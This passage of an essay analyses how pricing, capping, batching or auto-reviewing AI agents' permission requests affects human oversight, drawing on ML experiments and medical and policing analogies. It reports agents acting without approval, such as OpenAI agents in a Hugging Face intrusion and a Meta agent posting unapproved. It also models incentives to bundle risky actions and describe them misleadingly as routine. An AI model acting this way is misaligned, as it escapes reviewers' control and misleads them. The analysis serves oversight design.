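Rewarding a model for asking works less well when the replies are unreliable. When Li and colleagues used a much weaker model to play the user, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of the ambiguous queries. They checked eight of the weak model's replies by hand, and only one matched the user's intended meaning. Good questions therefore often went unrewarded because the answers were wrong.

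### What happens as the penalty rises

A rising penalty should remove the least useful requests first. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested several penalties with ARIA, a small program that decides when a cheap model should consult an expensive one, the advisor. The cheap model fixes faults in software. At certain moments, such as when the cheap model gets stuck or is about to submit its solution, ARIA chooses whether to call the advisor based on how far the work has got, whether an error has appeared, and whether the advisor has already helped.

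ARIA learns from practice runs. Each run scores 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus a fixed penalty for each consultation. A setting called *λ* controls the penalty and roughly equals the total deducted for consulting at every opportunity. At *λ* = 0.10, consulting throughout a task deducts about a tenth of the point awarded for success.

| Price setting *λ* | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost of running the test |
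|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| 0.35 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 |
| 0.50 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |
| No advisor | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |

ARIA clearly responded to the price, but it did not drop the least useful consultations first. Each consultation it gave up between the lowest and middle settings was worth about 19 percentage points of success, compared with about 10 between the middle and highest settings. This suggests that fewer requests are not necessarily better ones, but the pattern may be an accident of a small test, which had 50 tasks with three runs of each. The researchers also calculated the two higher settings from practice runs made at the lowest one, without letting ARIA practise again at each price.

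Timing mattered as much as the number of calls. Consulting the advisor at random, 2.53 times per task, solved only 28.0% of the tasks. When the coordinating model decided for itself, it consulted the advisor 0.41 times per task, mostly in the last third of the work, and solved 29.3%.

Li and colleagues also varied the strength of CIGAsk's bonus. With a bonus of 0.1 points, the model asked questions on 68.1% of the ambiguous queries and 17.5% of the clear ones. These rates rose to 87.3% and 26.0% at 0.3 points, then fell to 78.9% and 18.8% at 0.5. A stronger incentive did not steadily improve the model's judgment. But the setting changes the reward for good questions and the penalty for bad ones together, and they trained only one model at each level, so the dip at 0.5 could be chance.

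The effect of a charge depends on when it applies as well as on its size. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions of three larger models with different prices. They penalized computing costs only when the final answer was correct, because a model also penalized for costs on wrong answers can earn more reward by failing at lower cost. The model learned to ask several cheap questions in a row instead of one. The share of hard problems it solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 36.4% to 46.0%, at almost the same cost.

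Asking many short questions can be efficient when a machine answers them, but each one interrupts a person. If designers penalized approval requests by length, an agent might learn to split one request into several short ones, which would leave the reviewer worse off.

### Reading a price and learning one

A designer can easily change a price in the prompt, raising it when the reviewer is busy and lowering it when the queue is empty. But the price works only if the model reads the number, estimates its odds, combines the two and acts on the result.

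If the price on asking is part of the training reward, none of this is needed when the agent is in use, because training has already shaped the agent's habits. The drawback is that those habits stay the same even if the reviewer goes on holiday.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price per clarifying question and a price per word of the answer in the prompt, and deducted the same prices from the reward. For each query and pair of prices, they ran many conversations between the model and a simulated user. They then found which sequence of actions, such as asking first and then answering, earned the highest average reward, and trained the model on the best examples of that sequence. The training data therefore included cases where the same query led to a question at one price and an immediate answer at another.

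Before this training, the models did not adjust to the prices, even when the prompt told them to reason about which action would earn the most. Afterwards they did, including to prices that had not appeared in training.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got an even clearer result by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. Each example multiplied the error rate from the hint by the cost of an error and compared the product with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right decision in all but one test case, and the tests included a kind of task it had not trained on. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure and was right about 84% of the time.

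A model may not respond to prices even when they vary and appear in both the prompt and the reward. Ding and colleagues trained a model to read data files of unknown format, where it could either test the format first or run its code without testing. The relative price of the two options varied from task to task. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always tested first, whatever the prices. It varied its approach only when the prompt also gave estimated probabilities for each format.

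You et al. show how such a habit can look like a response to price. They fine-tuned three models on prompts with many different fees, waiting charges and levels of expert accuracy, and measured "regret", the points a model loses by not making the better choice. Regret fell by 59% to 87% on new questions, from between 0.100 and 0.129 points per question to between 0.016 and 0.041. In one comparison, they kept the waiting charge at 0.20 in every training prompt. Regret still fell by 51%, but the resulting model hardly ever changed its decision when the terms changed. It had apparently learned to answer without asking, which is usually right when help is expensive.

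The fully trained models reacted to the terms, but inconsistently. An expert who is right 90% of the time at a charge of 0.2 is worth as much as one who is right 80% of the time at a charge of 0.1, so a model should treat the two offers alike. When the researchers presented sets of three equivalent offers, the models' decisions differed within 5% to 10% of the sets before training and within 11% to 31% afterwards.

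Part of that increase is a side effect of progress, since a model that ignores the terms is perfectly consistent. The increase still matters in practice because a designer who builds a price from attention, delay and fatigue would want the agent to react to the total, and these models could react differently to the same total depending on how it was made up.

### Leaving the sum to a program

If a model can't be relied on to apply a price, ordinary software can do it instead. You and colleagues tried this with eight models and 2,000 trivia questions. They collected each model's answer and the answer of a larger model that served as the expert. A program then chose between the two by comparing the model's confidence with the expert's accuracy minus the charge. A correct answer was worth one point, and the program earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models did when they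 chose for themselves. Some of that gain comes from including very high charges, at which any program that doesn't ask will do well.

The program did just as well when it ignored confidence in individual answers and used one average accuracy figure for each model. In effect, it then asked about either every question or none, depending on the price. That is good enough for trivia but useless for approval requests, which are meant to pick out the few dangerous actions among many harmless ones. A program that puts a price on permission would need a risk estimate for each action.

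ARIA also takes the decision away from the model. So does Wang and colleagues' central program, which tells several agents when to search and when to ask. In their test with purchasing tasks, the agents carried out every step correctly. When the decision is made outside the model, the price is a setting in a program that the designer can inspect and change without retraining anything.

### From information to permission

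Nearly all of these experiments concern asking for help or missing information rather than permission. The decisions that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used come closest to permission, because the model has already chosen an action and has to decide whether a person should have the final word. But the person corrects the model's mistakes, and the task doesn't include dangerous actions that would benefit the model. The agent that Overman and Bayati trained for their Oversight Game learned to ask before risky actions and seldom before safe ones, but it learned this with a simulated person who almost always paid attention.

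Some of the rewards would not carry over to asking permission. CIGAsk rewards a question when the reply makes the correct answer more likely. An approval doesn't do that, so the agent would learn to stop asking. Rewarding the agent for preventing harm would avoid this, but harmful actions are too rare for it to see many in training unless the designer deliberately adds some.

The strongest models have also had little testing with a price. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol faced a stated price only on multiple-choice questions, and the leading models in HiL-Bench faced none. No published test appears to have charged a current frontier agent for approval requests and separately counted how many it dropped before harmless actions and before harmful ones. A company that wants to put a price in its agent's prompt can run a small version of this test itself by changing the price and checking whether the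 agent's requests change. The results from You and colleagues suggest also testing a prompt with no price, because the agent may ask less without one.

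## What happens when asking costs too much?

An agent that does respond to a price can end up asking too rarely. In the earlier case of 1,000 actions, an agent that paid 20 points per request took almost half of the harmful actions without asking, even though its only goal was to avoid harm. Most designers also reward an agent for finishing its work, which gives it another reason not to ask, because the reviewer might refuse.

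### When the agent wants its action to go ahead

Suppose an action has probability *p* of causing harm and is worth *v* points to the agent if taken. Asking permission loses the agent *c* points, and the reviewer refuses with probability *s*. The designer penalizes only unapproved harm. The agent's expected penalty for such harm, *F*, is the size of the penalty times the probability that somebody notices the harm and traces it to the agent.

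An agent that acts without asking expects to gain *v* − *pF*. One that asks expects (1 − *s*)*v* − *c*. It does better by asking when

*p* × *F* > *c* + *s* × *v*

The agent asks only if the penalty it expects for acting without asking is larger than the price of asking plus what it expects to lose through a refusal.

A more dangerous action increases the agent's expected penalty for acting without approval. It also increases the expected loss from asking, because a good reviewer is more likely to refuse it. Suppose the reviewer refuses 90% of harmful actions and no safe ones, and every action is worth 20 points to the agent. The agent then loses an average of 18 points for each harmful action it submits. If its expected penalty for unapproved harm is below 18 points, it will never ask, however dangerous the action and even if asking itself takes away no points. A careful reviewer makes this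 problem worse, since the agent would lose nothing to refusals if the reviewer approved everything.

For the 1,000 actions, of which 900 carry a 0.1% risk, 90 a 2% risk and 10 a 30% risk, the rule gives these numbers of requests:

| Expected penalty for unapproved harm | Requests at price 0 | At price 1 | At price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
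| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A designer who sees too few requests can raise the penalty. But when the price is 1, a penalty of 2,000 makes the agent ask about everything, like Takáts's banks under very high fines. Raising the price to 20 brings the number of requests back to 100, so the designer has to raise the price and the penalty together.

Even that fails if some kinds of harm are harder to notice than others. Suppose users notice every wrongly deleted file but only one data leak in 50. At a price of 1, the agent will ask about a leak with a 2% risk only if the full penalty is above 3,400 points. But with a penalty that high, it will also ask about every deletion with a 0.1% risk. The designer could set a separate penalty for leaks, but would need to know how many leaks go unnoticed.

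### If the software blocks the action

The agent's choice is different if software blocks the action until a reviewer approves it. The agent can then only ask or drop the action, and it asks when

(1 − *s*) × *v* > *c*

If the price is too high, the agent now leaves useful work undone instead of allowing harm. Suppose repairing an old bug earns the agent five points and asking permission loses it ten. The agent leaves the bug alone, even if the user would gladly have spent a minute approving the repair. The price discourages tasks that the reward undervalues, and the user may need those tasks more than others the agent still asks about.

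Blocking also works only for actions the software recognizes, and an agent may find another command that does the same thing. The designer has to rely on somebody noticing any action the software misses.

Several accounts from 2026 describe agents that acted where they should have asked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered in July that its own agents were behind an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the behaviour unintended and said the models had been running without its usual safeguards for an internal evaluation. An internal monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, but the company acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

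Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes a less serious case. A long-running OpenAI model started a coding session with higher permissions than it needed and tried a command that could have shut down several processes. OpenAI restricted access to the model, added safeguards, and tested them by replaying the earlier situations. The safeguards detected significantly more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the remaining failures low in severity.

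At Meta, an in-house agent posted an answer on a forum without the approval of the employee who had prompted it, according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*. Another employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A check for destructive commands would not have stopped the agent, because it only posted text.

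None of these accounts mentions a price on asking, so they are not evidence that prices cause under-asking, but they do suggest that agents sometimes act without permission when asking is free. Pochampally's test is stronger evidence because it also counted the cases where the model behaved well. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in more than half of the cases where people would have held back. Adding a price may discourage requests that the agent already makes too rarely.

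### Bundled and flattering requests

An agent can also pay less by putting several actions into one request. If it bundles ten actions, it pays a tenth as much for each. Suppose nine are harmless and the tenth has a 30% chance of destroying data. A reviewer who would refuse the tenth action by itself may approve the bundle, because refusing it would hold up the other nine. The designer could charge for each action instead, but then somebody would have to count the actions, and a single script can perform a hundred.

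An agent that wants approval has an incentive to describe its action as routine, even if it isn't. If the action is worth 20 points to the agent and this description lowers the chance of refusal from 27% to 7%, the description is worth four points on average. The incentive exists even without a price for asking, but a price strengthens it if the agent has to pay again to resubmit a refused request. Showing the reviewer the exact command makes a misleading description less useful, but only if the reviewer reads the command.

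Nobody appears to have measured how much of this agents would do under a high price. There is much better evidence on people.

### Paperwork as a price in medicine

American insurers often require prior authorization for an expensive drug, which means they pay only if the doctor first fills in a form explaining why the patient needs it. The form takes the same effort whether or not the insurer approves the request, so it works like a flat fee. A patient without authorization has to pay the full price of the drug.

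Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, measured the effect of requiring doctors to ask for authorization in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Medicare assigns many low-income members to a drug plan at random, and 91% of those in the study stayed in the plan they were given. Plans differed in which drugs required authorization, so the researchers could compare similar people in the same region and year who differed only in whether their doctor had to ask.

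The requirement reduced the share of people who took a drug by 26.9%. In earlier studies, insurers rejected only 1.5% to 15% of requests. Of every 100 patients who would take the drug if nobody had to ask, about 73 still take it under the requirement. If the insurer rejects 4% of requests, the rate that Brot and colleagues prefer, doctors must have made about 76 requests and never asked for the other 24 patients. A high approval rate can therefore hide many missing requests. If an agent's approval rate goes up after a designer introduces a price, the agent may have stopped asking about actions that the reviewer would refuse.

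The paperwork also reduced use by more than its cost would suggest. Brot and colleagues put that cost at about $22 per request for the doctor and insurer together, yet the paperwork reduced use as much as raising the patient's own charge from nothing to $441 per prescription would have. The comparison is rough, because they estimated the effect of charges from a different group of patients. One likely reason for the large drop is that the doctor does the paperwork while the patient gets the benefit. An agent that pays to warn its user is in the doctor's position. Brot and colleagues also suggest that some patients learn at the pharmacy that a form is missing and never go back to the doctor.

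Probably only some of the lost prescriptions were needless. About half of the patients who went without the restricted drug took another of the same type, and the rest took none. The reduction was smaller for types of drug with high expected benefits, such as those for diabetes and psychosis, so doctors seem to have made somewhat more effort when it mattered. But the reduction was larger for older and non-white patients. The effect on health was too uncertain to tell whether patients were better or worse off.

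Whether the requirement was worthwhile depends on which patients it stopped. It saved $96 in drug spending per person per year and cost $10 in paperwork, a net saving of $86. In the main estimate, the drugs patients went without were worth about $56 to them if the requirement stopped those who valued the drugs least, but $207 if it stopped people at random. Other methods gave lower values, and in one of them the requirement was worthwhile even if it stopped people at random.

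Insurers had mostly required prior authorization for expensive drugs that few people take. When Brot and colleagues simulated extending the requirement to every unrestricted drug, the extra paperwork cost more than the requirement saved. A designer who charges an agent for every request, including those about minor, common actions, could get a similar result.

### Who gives up, and who gets refused

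People can go without approval because they never ask or because the reviewer refuses. *Screening Through Soft Spending Limits* (Gandhi and Shi, 2025) separates these two causes. In 2006 Medicare introduced a yearly limit of $1,740 per patient on physical therapy. Therapists could exceed it by declaring that they had documents showing a medical need, and Medicare then decided whether to pay.

The limit reduced spending by about 8%. Gandhi and Shi compared patients just below the limit with those from the year before, when there was no limit. Of the additional patients who stopped one week short of it, 42% had not tried to exceed it, and Medicare had refused the other 58%.

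The researchers predicted from each patient's medical history how much therapy they would have had without a limit, and used this as a measure of need. The burden of asking deterred patients with high and low need equally. Among patients who approached the limit, the share who stopped without asking rose by 7.9 percentage points, with no difference between the two groups. Only Medicare's decisions depended on need. Among patients who did ask, refusals rose by 22.1 points, and by considerably more for those with low need.

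For agents, this is the most discouraging result in the medical research, because a price is supposed to make the agent separate the requests that matter from those that don't. But past treatment is an imperfect measure of need, and patients with low need were already more likely to stop at that point before the limit existed. The lost therapy also did not lead to more hospital stays or emergency visits, although the records could not show whether patients were in more pain or less able to move.

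Medicare was 12.7 percentage points more likely to refuse patients of small practices than other patients with the same level of need, because small practices were slower to learn which documents it wanted. Similarly, an agent experienced at writing requests could get more approvals than its actions deserve.

Prior authorization works best where much of the use is known to be unnecessary. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026) reviews a programme that required approval for regular, non-emergency ambulance rides, a service that people had often misused. Spending on these rides fell by 77%, and researchers found that neither access to care nor health got worse. The results were much worse for Medicare patients who were already stable on cancer pills, nearly all of whom presumably still needed the drug. When their plans began to require authorization, their next refill was delayed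 by about ten days on average, and the odds that a patient stopped filling the prescription within four months were seven times as high.

A wrong refusal can also stand because challenging it takes more effort. According to AcademyHealth, patients and doctors appeal only 11.5% of refusals in private Medicare plans, although 80.7% of appeals succeed. Those who appeal tend to have stronger cases, so most of the other refusals may have been correct. But government auditors who checked a random sample found that 13% of refusals were for care that met Medicare's rules.

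### Exempting those who ask well

One way to avoid burdening good requests is to exempt people who have a record of making them. Texas passed a law in 2021 that does this for doctors. The American Medical Association's *New physician "gold card" law will cut prior authorization delays* explains that a doctor whose requests for a particular service had a 90% approval rate over six months no longer needs authorization for that service. Sorrel adds in *Health Plans Begin Implementing Prior Auth Exemption Process* that the doctor must have made at least five requests for it in that time.

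Only 3% of providers qualified for exemptions, according to testimony from the state's insurance department cited in The Hospitalist. AcademyHealth notes that doctors must earn a separate exemption for each service from each insurer, so one exemption might cover only brain scans for a single insurer's customers. No study has measured how the exemptions affected spending or health, so it is unknown whether exempt doctors began ordering more needless care.

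The same rule would exempt too many agents. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, so an agent could pass a 90% threshold even if its reviewers never read the requests. An agent that benefited from an exemption could also qualify by making nine harmless requests for every doubtful one. The threshold would be more informative if the designer applied it only to requests that somebody had checked carefully, or to planted commands with a known correct answer.

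### Fines for false burglar alarms

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, 94% to 98% of burglar alarm calls to police in the United States are false, and each takes about 20 minutes, usually for two officers. Many cities fine the owner for false alarms. The fine is like a request price that the city refunds whenever the request was worth making, and the police can usually tell after they arrive whether it was.

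False alarms seem to fall after cities introduce or raise fines. *Reducing False Security Alarm Calls for Police Service* (Gilbertson, 2005) followed the 414 alarm permits that one city issued in 1991 and found that false calls had dropped by about half on average by 1997, though some of the drop may have come from owners learning to use their systems. *False Alarm Fine Increase Led to Reduction in Dispatches, Memphis Police Say* (Security Sales & Integration) reports that Memphis police judged only 458 of nearly 62,500 alarm calls in 2016 to be valid, and that a later increase in fines reduced false alarms by 20%.

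Kuhns (2022), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Model Alarm Ordinance*, studied four places where fines rise with each further false alarm after one or two free ones. In Atlanta, the share of owners with no false alarm in a year rose from 68% in 2013 to 89% in 2020. But the number of registered alarms more than quadrupled over those years, and adding many owners with quiet alarms would raise the share even if nobody changed their habits. Total police dispatches to alarms grew. An alarm industry group commissioned the study and helped choose the four places, and Kuhns could not get figures from before the fines began.

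Even so, fines probably deter mostly needless calls. Owners can prevent many false alarms without weakening the alarm, for instance by learning the code, keeping pets away from the sensors, or replacing faulty equipment. They also have a strong reason to leave the alarm on, since it protects their own property. The risk to genuine calls comes mainly from the penalty for not paying. Police in Charlotte, one of the four places, stop responding to ordinary burglar alarms from owners who have not paid a fine within 30 days of the invoice, so a real burglary there could go unanswered. None of these studies counted such cases.

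Checking before sending a request can work as well as charging for it. In Little Rock, alarm companies must make two calls before they send for the police, and a police spokeswoman quoted by SecurityInfoWatch credited this rule in particular for the drop in false alarms. Agents can similarly look up who last used a file before asking whether to delete it.

A charge is more worrying when the person who pays it is not the one in danger. Golestani (2022) describes city ordinances that penalize landlords for properties with too many emergency calls, even if the caller is a victim of domestic violence. Critics argue that landlords may avoid the fine by evicting the tenant or telling them not to call, leaving the tenant without protection.

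### Nurses who hesitate to call for help

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, critical-care staff whom a nurse can call at any hour when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse. The call is free, but nurses who make it often face embarrassment or criticism. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six nurses at an Ontario hospital about how they decide whether to call. They also list many earlier studies in which nurses feared a reprimand for calling unnecessarily.

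The criticism is real. Most of the nurses interviewed for *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* had had frustrating, intimidating or distressing encounters with the team, and many no longer called on their own initiative. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a review of similar studies, links the fear of making an "incorrect" call to dismissive responses from the team and to nurses' lack of clinical experience.

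Some of the calls that staff don't make are needed. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review, describes a study by Shearer and colleagues of 570 patients in four Australian hospitals. Ten of the 23 unstable patients did not get a call they needed. Staff had usually recognized that the patient met the criteria for calling, and three quarters said they were quite or very concerned. But the most common reason they gave for not calling was that they felt the ward had the situation under control. Fear of criticism is therefore only part of the explanation, and ten patients are too few to show how large a part.

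Delays are common elsewhere too. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) found that staff failed to call the team in time in 22.1% of 285 cases at a Portuguese hospital. In a Brazilian study that the systematic review describes, the call came late for 21.4% of 1,148 patients, and these patients were more likely to die within 30 days. Doctors delayed more often than nurses (29.2% against 17.6%), so a nurse's fear of a doctor's disapproval can't fully explain the delays. Both studies include only patients for whom somebody eventually called.

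This fear may also prevent some needless calls, though nobody seems to have counted them. But it discourages reasonable calls too. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non-Technical Skills* quotes an exchange in which a patient has fainted and recovered, and the team responds, "So why'd you call?" Calling was reasonable because the nurse could not have known that the patient would recover, but the team judged the call by its outcome. Training that penalizes an agent for asking whenever the approved action proves harmless would make the same mistake, and the agent would learn not to ask in the uncertain cases where a second opinion is most useful.

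## Do limits, batching or automatic review work better than a price?

A price can deter necessary requests as well as unnecessary ones, and it has no effect if the agent ignores it. Designers can also reduce the reviewer's workload by capping the number of requests, arranging the work so that fewer actions need permission, or having a model answer the requests.

### A cap that refills

Website operators often limit traffic with a token bucket, and the same method can limit approval requests. The agent has a store of tokens and uses one for each request. New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the store is full.

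Suppose the store holds ten tokens and gains two an hour. At nine, the agent can send ten requests at once, but it then has to wait half an hour for each new token. If it sends only four, the store is back to eight by ten and full by eleven. Over an eight-hour day the agent can send at most 26 requests, so the reviewer may get a burst of requests but never a constant stream.

The agent loses no points for asking, but a token it uses now may not be available later, so each request has an implicit price. In the earlier case of 1,000 actions, asking about a high-risk action was worth 27 points and asking about a medium-risk action was worth 1.8. Suppose that, on average, two more high-risk actions will come up at random times before the next token arrives. The implicit price of a request is then 27 points times the chance that the agent will need that token for one of them.

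| Tokens left | Chance of needing this one for a high-risk action | Implicit price in points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 14% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 32% | 8.7 |
| 2 | 59% | 16 |
| 1 | 86% | 23 |

The agent should ask about a medium-risk action if it has five tokens but not if it has four. The price falls as tokens arrive and is close to zero when the store is full, because the next token would be lost unless the agent spent one first.

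The designer doesn't have to work out this price, but the agent has to forecast its own work to act on it. Models that ignore a price in the prompt will probably ignore an implicit one too, and use their tokens on whatever comes up first. The bucket also doesn't adjust to the reviewer's queue. Ten agents with full buckets could send 100 requests at once. A shared bucket would prevent that, but one careless agent could then use up all the tokens.

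### When the tokens run out

An agent with no tokens left can either wait or act without asking. Waiting delays the work by up to half an hour per request in this example. Acting without asking removes the protection on the days when the agent has faced the largest number of risky actions. An attacker could also easily exploit it by making the agent waste its tokens on harmless questions and then take harmful actions without review. A designer should therefore let the agent act without asking only when the user can easily undo the action.

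The software can also refuse the action and let the agent continue with other work. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode works like an allowance of zero requests, refusing every action that would otherwise have prompted the user. Anthropic recommends this mode for automated jobs where the permitted actions are known in advance.

### When a cap beats a price

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should put a price on an activity and when it should fix the amount. The two work equally well with perfect information, but they differ when the regulated party knows something the regulator doesn't. An agent, for example, may know how many risky actions today's work involves. If it pays a price for each request, the number of requests rises and falls with the work, whereas a cap stops that number from rising above a fixed level.

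Let *g* be the rate at which the benefit of one more request falls as requests accumulate, and *d* the rate at which its burden on the reviewer rises. If both follow straight lines, Weitzman's formula, put in terms of requests, gives the advantage of a price over a fixed number as

*σ*² × (*g* − *d*) / (2*g*²)

where *σ*² measures how unpredictable the benefit is. A price is better if the benefit falls faster than the burden rises, and a cap is better if the burden rises faster.

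Suppose an agent has as many quiet days as busy ones, with ten serious actions on a quiet day and 30 on a busy day. Reviewing a serious action prevents 20 minutes' worth of damage. Every day also has hundreds of minor actions, and reviewing one of those prevents only half a minute's worth. Each request takes two minutes to read. The designer can charge the agent the equivalent of two minutes per request, cap requests at 20 a day, or do both. Under a cap, the agent asks about serious actions first.

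The table shows the average time saved per day, minus reading time, for two reviewers. One reads requests equally well however many there are. The other skims every request on days with more than 20, which halves the benefit of each.

| Rule | Reviewer who stays careful | Reviewer who skims above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of two minutes | 360 minutes | 210 minutes |
| Cap of 20 | 263 minutes | 263 minutes |
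| Both | 270 minutes | 270 minutes |

The cap wastes the reviewer's time on quiet days, when the agent fills its allowance with minor requests, and leaves ten serious actions unreviewed on busy days. But if the reviewer starts skimming above 20 requests, the cap prevents a much larger loss. A higher price couldn't do the same, because the serious requests are all worth the same amount, so it would deter all of them or none. For that reviewer, a small price and a cap work best together, because the price removes the minor requests and the cap prevents overload.

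So the choice depends on whether people tire gradually or suddenly, and there is little evidence on that. Anthropic published its testers' catch rates from early in a session and from after 50 or more prompts, but none from in between.

### Google's limit on pages

Google limits interruptions for its on-call engineers, who respond when a service fails, to two incidents in a 12-hour shift. According to *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, the limit is two because an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause and writing up what happened.

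The software still sends the third page, since it may report a real outage. If a team keeps going over the limit, it removes noisy alerts or fixes the faulty service. In extreme cases, it can hand the pager back to the developers who built the service until they improve it. The developers then have to answer the interruptions their service causes, which gives them a strong incentive to reduce them. Google's limit therefore triggers repairs and, in the worst cases, acts as something close to a price.

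The same division gives a rough limit for approval requests. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues described earlier, people took a median of 33 seconds to decide with the most informative display. At that pace, someone who can spare half an hour a day could review about 54 requests. Anthropic says developers make "dozens or hundreds" of such decisions every day.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes a similar limit for people who oversee agents. A company would set a maximum load for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. If requests exceeded that limit, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. An agent that acts when its tokens run out could let a risky action through, but none of these responses would.

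To find the right maximum, a company has to know when people stop reading. Like Mitchell and colleagues, Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with planted errors. For real cases, someone with plenty of time first decides the right answer, and the company then compares it with what reviewers decided at their normal pace. The company would also track how long requests wait, how long reviewers look at them and how often reviewers refuse them.

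Nobody has tested whether such a limit improves review, but a company could use the planted errors to check whether its own limit is too high. It could also use them to help set a price, which depends on the same decline in the catch rate. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to pause an agent or reverse its work, because a reviewer who can only approve or reject requests can't do much about a pattern of bad ones.

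### Letting safe actions through

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a software barrier that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Inside it, the agent can act without asking permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox, which eliminated about 93% of possible requests without anyone having to judge them.

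But a sandbox takes work to maintain. Anthropic points out that someone has to configure each new capability and that anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Agents can still damage the files they are allowed to edit.

Standing permissions, which let a kind of action through every time, are easier to set up but also easier to get wrong. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI, like many Claude Code users, allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had given standing permission to a command that starts another copy of Codex without its protections. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for developers, advises allowing specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and widening the sandbox to cover routine work. Claude Code's auto mode suspends permissions as broad as the "python" one until the user leaves that mode.

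Companies can also sort actions by risk. OpenAI lets its own Codex agents connect to expected internet addresses, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a similar scheme for proposed code changes. A file in the project sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the project, and in which parts Claude may approve them.

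Risk tiers focus the reviewer's attention on risky actions, as long as the rules put actions in the right tier. They work well when the command or the destination shows the danger. In Hossain's experiment, the file report.csv would have passed as routine because neither revealed the danger.

### Asking about several things at once

Software can also hold requests and show them in batches. Suppose a reviewer loses two minutes of concentration to each interruption and takes half a minute to read each request. Handling 20 requests separately would take 50 minutes, while handling them in four batches would take 18. The agent has to wait longer for each answer, so batching suits an agent with other work to do. The reviewer should still answer each request in a batch separately, to avoid the problem with bundled requests described earlier.

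Users can go further and approve a whole plan at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal before it edits anything. The user can send the plan back, approve it and check each edit, or approve it and leave the rest to auto mode. Users reject plans far more often than individual commands, but a plan can't include dangers the agent hasn't discovered yet, and one approval may cover hundreds of later actions.

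### Predicting what the user would say

A permission assistant tries to answer on the user's behalf. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people whether an imaginary personal assistant could share particular data with particular tools. They then gave a language model some of a person's answers, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly, and had it predict that person's other answers.

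The model was right 85.1% of the time. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that the user would have refused. When it answered only the requests it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided just 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would then decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and leave 741 to the user.

Without any of the user's past choices, the assistant was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than the 69.3% it would have scored by approving everything. Choices from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%. These figures probably overstate the assistant's accuracy, because the test used only requests that people had said they would always or never allow, not those they were unsure about.

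About 85% of participants gave the same answer to every request about entertainment or about home devices, but only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. A single standing permission could therefore cover entertainment for most people. It would probably work less well for finance, because many people will share a savings goal but not an account number.

Even an assistant that perfectly predicts what the user would choose may approve something unsafe. If it learned from people who approve dangerous commands without reading them, it would approve dangerous commands too. It is better suited to questions of preference, such as who may see a person's travel plans, than to spotting harm.

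### What browsers learned about quieter prompts

Web browsers had the same problem with websites that ask to send notifications. Sites could ask without penalty, so they asked often. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues report in *Shhh...be quiet!* (2021) that 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome were about notifications. Users granted only 10% of these on desktop and 21% on Android.

In 2020 Chrome introduced a less intrusive prompt for notification requests that people could easily ignore. Chrome showed it to users who often refused notifications and on websites whose requests most visitors refused. In a randomized comparison covering more than 40 million users, the new prompt cut unnecessary actions on the prompts by up to 30% and reduced the share of requests granted by less than 5%.

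Chrome thus penalized only websites with a poor record of asking, by making their prompts less visible. The exemptions for doctors apply the same idea by rewarding good records. For agents, though, the method works only with optional actions. A website can do without notifications, and an ignored prompt counts as a no. If an agent needs an answer to finish its task, a prompt that is easy to miss may stall the work for hours.

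### How auto mode decides

The methods so far reduce the number of requests. An automatic reviewer answers them instead.

Anthropic explains that Claude Code's auto mode lets through actions that only read or search, and actions that the user's narrower rules allow. It also lets through most edits to files inside the project, since the user can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier.

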